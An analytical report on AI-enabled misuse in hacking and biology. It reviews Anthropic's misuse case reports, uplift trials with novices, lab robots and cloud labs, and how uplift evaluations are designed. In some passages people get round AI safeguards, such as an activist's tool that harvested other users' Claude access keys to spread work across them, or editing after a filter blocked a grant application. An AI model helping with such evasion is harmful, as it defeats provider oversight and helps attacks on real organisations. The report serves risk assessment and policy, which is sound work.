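Anthropic reports that anyone can now download public agent frameworks that reproduce much of what the Chinese campaign used, and that several of the groups it caught had done so. Novices can therefore get, for free, some of the scaffolding that would otherwise give experts a large advantage.

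One user of such a framework was a French-speaking political activist who worked alone in spring 2026 and attacked European parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14. With Claude's help, they exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and built a search engine for stolen personal data. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. The case is strong evidence of what one person can now do, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled the activist was beforehand. The activist also built a tool to find other people's Claude access keys and spread the work across them, which suggests some technical ability even if Claude wrote the code.

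It can be hard to tell whether an attacker is a novice, even when investigators know who it is. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were computing undergraduates. Several companies' biological thresholds count a person with a basic technical background as a novice, and by analogy a computing undergraduate might be a novice at hacking. But one of the two had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group's agents kept searching for vulnerabilities while their owners were away, and found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a single month.

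### Can investigators still tell who is skilled?

AWS could judge the FortiGate attacker's skill because it could see the failures of the person working between the AI and the victim's computer. When an agent does the work, the agent leaves most of the traces. Investigators can tell from signs of AI-written code how someone produced a program, but not whether they could have written it themselves. Both the Russian spies and the FortiGate attacker, for example, used AI to write code.

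Carelessness is also a poor guide to skill. The FortiGate attacker, the Mexican attackers and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates all left parts of their own systems exposed, but an agent can make a careless person effective, and a competent hacker may not bother to hide. Investigators learned the details of the first two cases from files the attackers had failed to protect, so attackers who clean up after themselves are probably underrepresented among public cases, whatever their skill.

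Conversations with the AI are better evidence, because they show what a person asked for and whether that person noticed mistakes. Anthropic can study these conversations, but only on its own service, and outsiders can't check its interpretation. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. Anthropic may benefit from making its models look powerful, although reports of crimes committed with them also embarrass it. The company says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. They therefore don't show how many unskilled people tried something similar and failed, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

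In a broader study for Anthropic, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts together because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is, not the chance that an attack succeeds.

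The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The change in behaviour may also be smaller than it looks, because a small rise in the average risk score can move many accounts past the medium-risk threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in the average would produce the whole increase.

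The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, so attackers did not become more versatile. They shifted somewhat from writing malicious software to working inside victims' networks, such as looking for user accounts and automating data theft. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model to move from one machine to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

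Guru and colleagues argue that the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. The Chinese espionage campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The specific techniques a person asks for are more revealing, and moving between machines was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. But Guru and colleagues expect this signal to weaken as such requests become common, leaving the scaffolding as the main difference between attackers.

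Technical skill was also a weak predictor of the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared).

Skill may matter more than the correlation suggests. Anthropic inferred skill from users' activity, and errors in that rating would weaken the correlation. The score also gives points for the model's contribution, which is likely to be larger for people who can do less themselves. A beginner who needed help with everything could score as high as an expert who needed little help and did more damage. The sample also leaves out people who gave up too early to leave a detailed history. The study better supports the narrower claim that the number of techniques people use is a poor sign of how dangerous they are.

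One result also gives some reason to doubt that agents are what makes attackers dangerous. Although 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, those that used only the ordinary chat interface had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. In several of the most serious cases in Anthropic's later report, a person also directed every step.

### The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases

There is no comparable record of novices using agents to make biological weapons. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved people the company calls "working scientists", and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", a stronger phrase than Anthropic's wording, but also reports that the company could not determine whether the research was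 legitimate.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and does not list anyone's qualifications, but their work gives a fair idea of their training.

| Subject | Who was involved | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Users of a research platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, some with military links | Edited research documents, after a safety filter had blocked an earlier grant application |
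| Bird flu | A researcher in a credible institutional setting | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks |
| Viruses related to smallpox | A customer of an access reseller, seeking a grant for work at a state-associated laboratory | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them |
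| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with computer-based redesign and progress reports |

These people were much closer to experts than to novices, and the help they received varied. In the bird flu case, the safety filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the researcher to weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. The filters did little to impede the venom and toxin projects, in which trained scientists were working on new molecules. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filters are meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

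The absence of novices from the five cases is weak evidence that novices pose no danger. If a filter stops a beginner at the first question, there is no long history to investigate. Anthropic also looked where it expected to find professionals. One search covered 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the five cases, Claude contributed planning, analysis, programming and writing, while people who already had the training did any laboratory work.

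## Can an agent replace hands-on skill in biology and chemistry?

Claude Code could take over RAND's hacking challenges because hacking happens inside computers, but Claude could not have taken over the laboratory work in Anthropic's biology cases in the same way. A hacking agent types a command, reads the result within seconds and tries something else if it fails. In a laboratory, a person or a machine has to measure out the liquids, keep the cells alive and notice when something looks wrong. A mistake may not show for days, and by then any of several steps could have caused it. The agent sees only what somebody photographs, measures or describes to it.

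Long procedures make this worse. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50% chance each have less than a 1% chance of all succeeding. That assumes one try per step. With three independent tries at each, the overall chance would be 39%. But a novice's tries are not independent if the same bad habit spoils all of them, so the overall chance depends heavily on how quickly people learn.

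### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in the 1970s among physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He reported that no laboratory copied the laser from published papers alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

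Collins later distinguished three types of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they keep it secret or don't realise the reader needs it. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part. For example, cycling in traffic requires a sense of what other road users expect.

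Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, applied such ideas to past biological weapons programmes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that to succeed, programmes needed not only money, materials and documents but also specialists who had worked together for a long time and managers who let them share what they knew. Secrecy often prevented this sharing. Even when one Soviet facility passed detailed instructions to another, experienced staff had to go too, and production took years to get working.

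Software can supply much of the relational knowledge. A model is trained on manuals, papers and forum discussions, and can answer questions that a manual's writer did not foresee. It cannot give anyone manual skill, but it can suggest what to practise, and a robot may make that skill unnecessary. Collective knowledge is a mixed case because one model can cover several specialists' fields and so replace some of the coordination between them, but scientists in the programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied also learned from colleagues' unrecorded failures.

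People who know laboratories well disagree about how much of a barrier the rest is. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under a mentor. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn even pipetting, which means measuring and moving small amounts of liquid. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. Writing for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, they estimate learning times as follows.

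| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Finding the cause of a failure that no manual covers | Years |

These figures come from the scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, and nobody has measured them in a trial. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills, which thousands of school and university students learn every year. However, a person working in secret would not have the teachers that most of those students have.

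If the estimates are roughly right, AI could matter a good deal even without a robot, because manual technique is the quickest skill to train and the slowest is diagnosing what went wrong, which a model can help with in words. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments. With a few weeks of practice and a model's advice, a novice might get by without years of experience, provided they can describe the problem accurately and the advice is right.

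### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that tested something close to this. The nonprofit Active Site ran it over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants attempted five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The AI only gave advice, and the participants did all the work by hand.

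Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks at the core of the procedure, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked experienced forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. This group predicted 12% success without AI and 27% with it, underestimating how hard the work would be for beginners in both groups.

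People with AI did better on the individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was clearer among people who attended nearly every session, at 80% against 63%. Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI typically multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. As in RAND's chatbot trial, AI helped people make progress more than it helped them finish.

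The cell culture result suggests that tacit knowledge is not an insurmountable barrier. The task depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, yet more than half of the people without AI learned it with no teacher, though they did have videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody's hands conveys somatic knowledge better than text does. Over the weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

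Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a novice working alone would have had to arrange. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. On the other hand, the AI models in the study are now well over a year old, and they caused some of the failures.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans traced those failures using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a two-part task. Participants first had to choose pieces of DNA that would fit together and a suitable method for joining them, which can be done on a computer. Then they had to join the pieces at the bench.

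Rodriguez and colleagues found that of the 56 people with AI who had asked for the right materials, only 29 went to the bench with a plan that could work. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41%. The original analysis had counted all 56, which put the rate at 21% and made the bench look like the main obstacle.

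The advice was partly at fault, since the models often recommended the wrong pieces. AISI found a similar weakness in 2025, when models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a design but often failed to put them in the right order. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they handle badly written questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. But the 29 participants with a workable plan may have been more careful than the rest, which would inflate their 41% success rate, and 17 of them still failed.

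AISI gives a more positive account of its own laboratory studies. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on work with liquids, cells and chemicals) with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Here too, the AI advised and people did the work. AISI does not state how many people took part or how a group without AI performed, so readers can't estimate uplift from the result. Heavy users may also have been more diligent, which could explain their success. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the amount of AI use did not predict success at cell culture.

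### The part that happens on a computer

Much of biology is planning, design and analysis, and AI makes far more difference here. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight test sets. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and the other 47, who took on the programming tasks, had scientific or technical backgrounds and could code. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants who could consult AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

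The underlying rates are less dramatic than the multiple. The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, but about five in six answers were still wrong. The questions were hard for everybody, however. On three of the four test sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

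The models often did better alone than with a novice. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. The novices had used older models, which explains part of the gap. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study of the test had already reached 44%. The novices seem to have missed good answers by asking poorly or choosing the wrong one, much as competitors in the university hacking contest left out information their assistant needed.

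AISI tested a task closer to laboratory work, in which non-experts wrote a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate with the internet alone, for example, would correspond to 54% with AI. The participants did not carry out their protocols, so this figure does not measure how many could have made the experiment work.

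In each of these studies a person did the work and the AI helped, but in *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave the work to agents. They gave eight models programming tools and tasks that included designing pieces of DNA to fit together into a longer sequence, and writing code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. For comparison, they paid biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience to do the same tasks without AI, allowing up to five hours for each.

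All the agents outperformed the median expert. The experts averaged 33% on DNA design (12 people) and 20% on the robot code (nine people). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote correct robot code in all ten of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on DNA design, but it refused more than half of the attempts, so its score is less certain than theirs.

The expert groups were small, and the tasks needed programming as well as biology. Some experts lost marks through faulty code, and a biologist working with a programmer might have done much better. Still, an untrained person who wanted this work done would get a better result from one of these agents than from a typical expert working alone. Agents are also beginning to operate specialist design software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could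 manage the first steps of using it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that carry out some design work from start to finish.

SecureBio staff wrote or co-wrote most of the studies that make the barrier look low, including *ABC-Bench*. The studies' methods are open to inspection, but few independent groups have repeated the work.

### When a robot does the pipetting

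Liu and colleagues also tried the robot code on a real machine. They gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, the manufacturer's instructions for a commercial kit that joins pieces of DNA. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the robot's work surface, told it where the materials were and how concentrated the DNA was, and passed on any error messages. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code, and the robot moved the liquids. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the intended DNA.

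The model did better here than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it did not always check its own work in the simulator, whereas here the assistant kept returning error messages to it until the code ran. The assistant needed little knowledge of biology for that. But somebody had to own the robot, stock it and put each liquid in the right place. The robot also did just one step of a longer job, with a kit made to be reliable. Three successes out of three can't rule out a fairly high failure rate either, because a true success rate of 50% would still produce three in a row one time in eight.

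Robots can take on some work that seems to depend on touch and sight. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which agents direct a two-armed robot and check its work for errors. BioMARS grew cells about as well as people did by hand. In the Active Site trial, a third of the AI group failed at this task.

In chemistry, ChemCrow combined GPT-4, a model from 2023, with specialist software and a robotic platform to plan and carry out syntheses. Coscientist used GPT-4 to design, run and improve reactions on automated equipment. Their success with such an old model suggests that access to suitable machines limited these systems more than planning did. Specialists had built and equipped both systems, and the experiments did not test whether a newcomer could set one up.

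Chan and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that AI's uplift is mainly digital and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. This conclusion fits the trials of novices better than the robot experiments, where most of the skill was already built into the equipment before the agent started.

### Hiring somebody else's hands

A person who can't do laboratory work could also pay for it. The oldest way is to hire a contract research organisation, a company that carries out experiments for clients. These companies still rely heavily on skilled human labour, according to Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science*, so the customer gets the staff's tacit knowledge as well as their manual work. But the customer has to specify the work and deal with scientists who can understand what it is for. An agent might draft the specification, but the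 company still has to accept the customer as a client.

Cloud laboratories replace most of those staff with robots that customers operate remotely through software. Transcriptic, an early company, used enclosed cells about the size of a parking space, each holding about 20 devices (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). In principle this suits an agent very well, since it turns laboratory work into code.

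In practice, few outsiders can use a cloud laboratory. A 2025 overview, summarised on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page, covered 15 of them worldwide, but most appear to be companies' internal facilities, according to a biologist's forum post, *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*. The post counts only a handful open to paying scientists. Contracts at one reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for specifying experiments, and its staff work with customers to adapt a procedure to the machines. The post argues that this effort is worthwhile mainly for people who want to run the same procedure many times, and not for one-off work.

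Accounts differ on how much an agent can already do in a robotic laboratory. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 "autonomously operated" 36,000 experiments in one and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The forum post, discussing OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, says that engineers had to adjust materials by hand and that the process was far from fully autonomous. These accounts could both be true if GPT-5 chose the experiments and people kept the laboratory running, in which case a novice would also rely on those people.

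The providers' staff are also the first check, since they ask about a customer's procedure and its purpose, according to the post. The post recommends that providers screen both the DNA and the planned experiments for hazards and verify the customer's identity, and that governments everywhere require this. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) note in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that export controls can also apply when a customer abroad receives sensitive technology or software, though new companies often know little about these controls. They consider current screening too limited to reliably deter a determined customer. They also expect that a cloud laboratory would usually help with only some steps of a weapons programme.

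Access to cloud laboratories may widen. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) summary describes a bill that would have the US National Science Foundation set up a national network of these laboratories for researchers. If more people can book robot time through a simple interface, price and awkward software will keep fewer people out, so the questions the provider asks will matter more.

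The remaining option is to buy a robot. Liquid-handling robots start at about $16,000, and a coding agent can control one. But they work with a limited range of other instruments, and the forum post warns that hardware problems may make a robot more trouble than learning to pipette. No provider's staff review the work, so any outside check has to come earlier, when the owner buys materials. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Suppliers can compare orders with known dangerous sequences, although AI-assisted design is making this screening harder.

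### How far the hacking result carries over

An operator's training in biology adds little to the computer-based tasks, just as knowledge of hacking added little in RAND's challenges. In Liu and colleagues' study, agents can design DNA and write robot code better than most experts, and a novice who interferes may make the result worse.

The agent finished everything in RAND's challenges, but in a laboratory, a person's bench skill still limits what a good plan can achieve. In the DNA-joining task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, 12 of 77 people with AI succeeded, or 16%. If an agent had given all 77 a workable plan, and all of them had been as capable at the bench as the 29 who had one, about 32 would have succeeded, or 41%. That would be a large uplift from better planning alone, but most people would still have failed at a single task, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

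This limit is based on beginners who had eight weeks to learn, and longer practice or better robots would raise it. The limit may be higher in chemistry where automated equipment already suits the reaction, but demonstrations by specialists are poor evidence of what a beginner could do. For now, an unskilled person with a capable agent needs either weeks of practice in a working laboratory or a company willing to do the work for them. Hiring a company depends more on money and a credible identity than on knowledge of biology.

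## Do the novice and expert categories still tell us anything?

Skill-based thresholds sort people by what they can do before they get the model. That made sense for chatbots, because the person still did the work. With an agent, what the person adds after handing the work over matters more. People still add a great deal in a laboratory, but Sperisen and colleagues found that they added almost nothing in RAND's hacking challenges.

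This contribution can be measured as the success rate of people directing an agent minus the success rate of the same agent working alone. If the difference is close to zero for both novices and experts, there is a good case for dropping the categories.

### The case for dropping them

The figures in this example are invented. Novices and experts attempt the same harmful task, first with ordinary tools and then with an agent. The agent also attempts it unsupervised and succeeds 55% of the time.

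| Group | Success without AI | Success with the agent | Uplift | Added to the agent's own 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 58% | 56 points | 3 points |
| Experts | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20 points |

The agent narrows the gap between novices and experts from 58 points to 17, and a novice using it does almost as well as an expert without AI. A threshold that depends on telling the two groups apart therefore has a much smaller difference to work with.

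The novices' uplift is also almost the same as the agent's own success rate. The agent alone succeeds 55% of the time, novices add 3 points, and they would have succeeded 2% of the time without it, so the uplift is 55 + 3 − 2 = 56 points. When the novices' contribution and their unaided success rate are both this small, a trial with human participants is mostly a slow and expensive test of the agent. A developer who tested only the agent and subtracted the novices' known 2% would get 53 points, and would surely make the same decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3 points that novices add, a trial would need about 4,300 novices and as many unattended runs.

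Tests of agents alone already exist. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and, Help Net Security reports, a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. With only ten runs, the second result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But more runs take only computer time, without the extra recruiting that a larger human trial requires.

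A human trial can even understate the danger. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using models, which means the novices often made the results worse. Suppose the novices in the example had interfered and lowered the agent's success rate to 40%. The trial would measure an uplift of 38 points, but a novice who typed in the request and left the agent alone would get an uplift of 53 points.

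Guru and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the accounts that Anthropic banned. They argue that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise their agents, and no longer in technical skill. When they removed skill from their risk score, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because skill was only one of several items in a component worth at most 35 of the 100 points, so removing it could not have changed the ranking much. The skill ratings are also uncertain, since Claude inferred them from people's prompts and use of tools.

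### What an operator may still need to know

The experts in the example add 20 points to what the agent achieves alone. In a real attack, such an advantage could come from choosing better targets, judging the agent's output, stepping in when it fails, or avoiding detection.

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, concludes that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs, but that attackers still need access to the target, a way to validate results, and operational judgement. Attacking an industrial site also requires an understanding of the physical process and of how engineers set up the site. Without this knowledge, an attacker may not know which computer is worth attacking. An agent can supply some of it, as Claude did when it recognised the industrial server at the Monterrey water utility. But according to Guru and colleagues, the operators in the Chinese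 espionage campaign set the strategy and directed the final removal of data themselves. Nobody outside the group knows whether the agent could have made those decisions equally well.

Beginners at the university hacking contest struggled to judge the assistant's output. The expert who reviewed chat logs for Tang and colleagues saw people with little security knowledge get stuck in "rabbit holes", where they gave the assistant too little information at the start and then kept refining an approach that could not work. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly pasted in the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for inexperienced users' tasks overall. Experts told the assistant what they suspected and passed on clues, such as an odd delay in a server's replies.

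These people used a chat assistant, whereas an agent would have collected much of the missing information itself. But the reviewer saw autonomous agents get stuck in the same way, so an expert supervisor might still have helped.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that operators without expertise may be unable to step in when an AI invents facts, misreads the situation or is manipulated by an opponent. The warning concerns security staff who lose their skills by relying on AI, but an attacker who never had those skills would be in the same position.

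*AEGIS* (2026) describes agents' failures in more detail, comparing their decisions at the points where they got stuck in simulated attacks with what a skilled security tester would typically have done with the same information. The agents assumed that uncertain routes were closed, while a tester would have tried them. They concentrated on one part of the network before exploring the rest, and dealt with foreseeable problems only after these had occurred. One agent kept losing its connection to a machine and broke in again each time instead of setting up a more stable connection.

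An expert watching the agent could correct any of these mistakes with a short instruction, while a novice might not notice them. But these are weaknesses of particular agents, and newer agents may not share them. The agents that solved AISI's hardened network later in 2026 had to work out new techniques without help.

Expertise may remain useful longest in avoiding detection, which was GPT-6 Astra's weak point in Irregular's tests. An experienced criminal also knows things that aren't in the victim's network, such as how investigators trace accounts and payments. Most hacking tests don't measure this knowledge or the ability to choose a worthwhile target, so they will tend to understate how useful experts are.

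However, a threshold that classifies people by their scientific or technical education could miss skill at using AI, which may also affect how much they get out of the model. In Tang and colleagues' study, people with more experience of using AI for security challenges succeeded at 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The less experienced users also ran into 91% of the errors caused by safety restrictions. Of the three people who knew a fair amount about security but had little experience with AI, two solved at most one challenge. Three people are too few to settle anything, and experience of using AI for security challenges also involves some practice at hacking.

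### What experts gain

The success rate per attempt doesn't measure how many attacks a person can make or how much damage each one does. An agent might make a type of attack possible for novices and let experts carry it out faster or on a larger scale.

The NeuroGrid contest offers some evidence of this. Hack The Box reported that teams with agents had an advantage in challenges solved, which shrank steadily towards the top of the ranking, but the stronger teams gained more speed. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite teams with agents were 312% faster, or about four times as fast, while weaker teams with agents were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got caught in unproductive loops. These are the same self-selected teams, ranked by their results, so the figures don't show how an agent would affect a given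 person's performance.

If the pattern is real, it could reverse the comparison in the invented example. Suppose each person used to make one attempt a month, and the agent lets experts make four. An expert goes from 0.6 successes a month to 3, a gain of 2.4. A novice who still makes one attempt gains 0.56. The expert gains over four times as much, despite a much smaller uplift per attempt. But if the novice can also make four attempts, the novice gains 2.3 and the expert's advantage almost disappears. The result depends on whether running several agents at once takes skill, which no trial has measured.

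Success rates also don't measure damage. An expert who uses the time saved to prepare a more harmful attack may succeed no more often than before. This is one reason to keep a separate threshold for help to experts, as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

### A test that admits only low-skilled people

The categories also help answer the policy question of who can now do harm but could not before. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) designed an evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift around this question in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, admitted only people with a little relevant education but not too much.

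| Field | Least education allowed | Most education allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or similar | An unfinished major or minor in the field |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or similar, with relevant coursework |
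| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Participants could also have practical experience equivalent to an unfinished chemistry or biology degree. These limits do not match the companies' categories very well. Anthropic's threshold gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, but someone with a chemistry degree would have been too qualified for the chemical part of this study.

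The 527 participants each wrote a plan for a fictional attack, which nobody carried out. Some had only a search engine, others could use the conversational model from the start, and a third group planned with a search engine and then revised their plans with the model on a second day. This design let Gupta and colleagues separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Uplift counted as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans.

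Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the model had given expert-level instruction in all four fields. The criterion was that specialists rate at least 10% of the sample as expert-level, and the actual share ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. A test of the model's instruction alone would have flagged all four fields, while the comparison between people flagged only one. A human trial can therefore add a good deal when a model only advises. But the standard was demanding and each group had only about 45 people per field, so the study doesn't show that uplift was zero in the other three.

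Amazon responded by changing the model's training and its content filters. A repeat test no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Would the same exclusions make sense for an agent?

In three of the four fields, Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because such people could not turn the model's instructions into action and would face obstacles at every stage. They included untrained people in the nuclear scenario because it was about acquiring and smuggling material, which no ordinary course teaches.

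The first reason fails wherever an agent can carry out its own instructions, as it can on a computer, because nobody has to understand the technical terms for the agent to act on them. Even with chatbots, people without training can now get good answers. Some of the ten non-scientists in Zhang and colleagues' study would probably have been below Gupta and colleagues' minimum. This group answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and access to AI roughly quadrupled scores on a test about human pathogens.

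The reason still partly applies in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that a model's strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much it helps there. But one college course is a poor measure of the skill that remains scarce in a laboratory. A cell biology course may involve little practical work, while a laboratory assistant who learned on the job might never have taken one. If an agent supplies the theory, a minimum based on hands-on experience would make more sense.

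The study could not check whether the obstacles at every stage would have stopped untrained people, because it admitted none outside the nuclear group. Adding a small untrained group would test the assumption that they would. This would be especially worthwhile with an agent, since its help is most likely to be new to untrained people.

Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people because they could already plan an attack, and including them would confuse existing ability with uplift and inflate the result. That should not happen in a randomised comparison, which subtracts existing ability. In the invented example, a group made up equally of novices and experts would go from 31% to 66.5%, an uplift of 35.5 points, which is lower than the novices' 56 points and describes neither group. This is a good reason to report the two groups separately, but it does not justify excluding the experts.

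The other reason for excluding skilled people is that most company policies are concerned with people a model newly enables, and experts were already a threat. This reason holds up better than the others when agents supply the skill, but it overlooks that people are experts only in particular fields. A skilled hacker may be a novice at industrial systems, as the Monterrey attackers seem to have been, and a chemist may be a novice at programming. An agent that covers several fields could let such people do something new, so the study's limits would have to apply to each part of a task separately.

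The study's outcome measure would also have to change. Its participants produced written plans, and specialists estimated whether the plans would work. With an agent, the developer would want to know how much of a harmless stand-in task the agent completed.

### Risk estimates for attackers at different levels

Another approach is to estimate how much AI adds to the risk from attackers at each level of ability. In a set of nine cyber risk models from December 2025, this uplift had no clear link to the attackers' level. Taken at face value, this supports dropping the categories.

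The models use a five-level scale that runs from amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers (level 1) to top-priority operations by the most capable states (level 5). The scale was designed to rate operations, so a high level reflects organisation and money as well as personal skill. Each model combines a level with a type of target and a method of attack. For example, one model covers hobbyists sending deceptive emails, another covers level-3 criminals using ransomware against small businesses, and another covers espionage by states.

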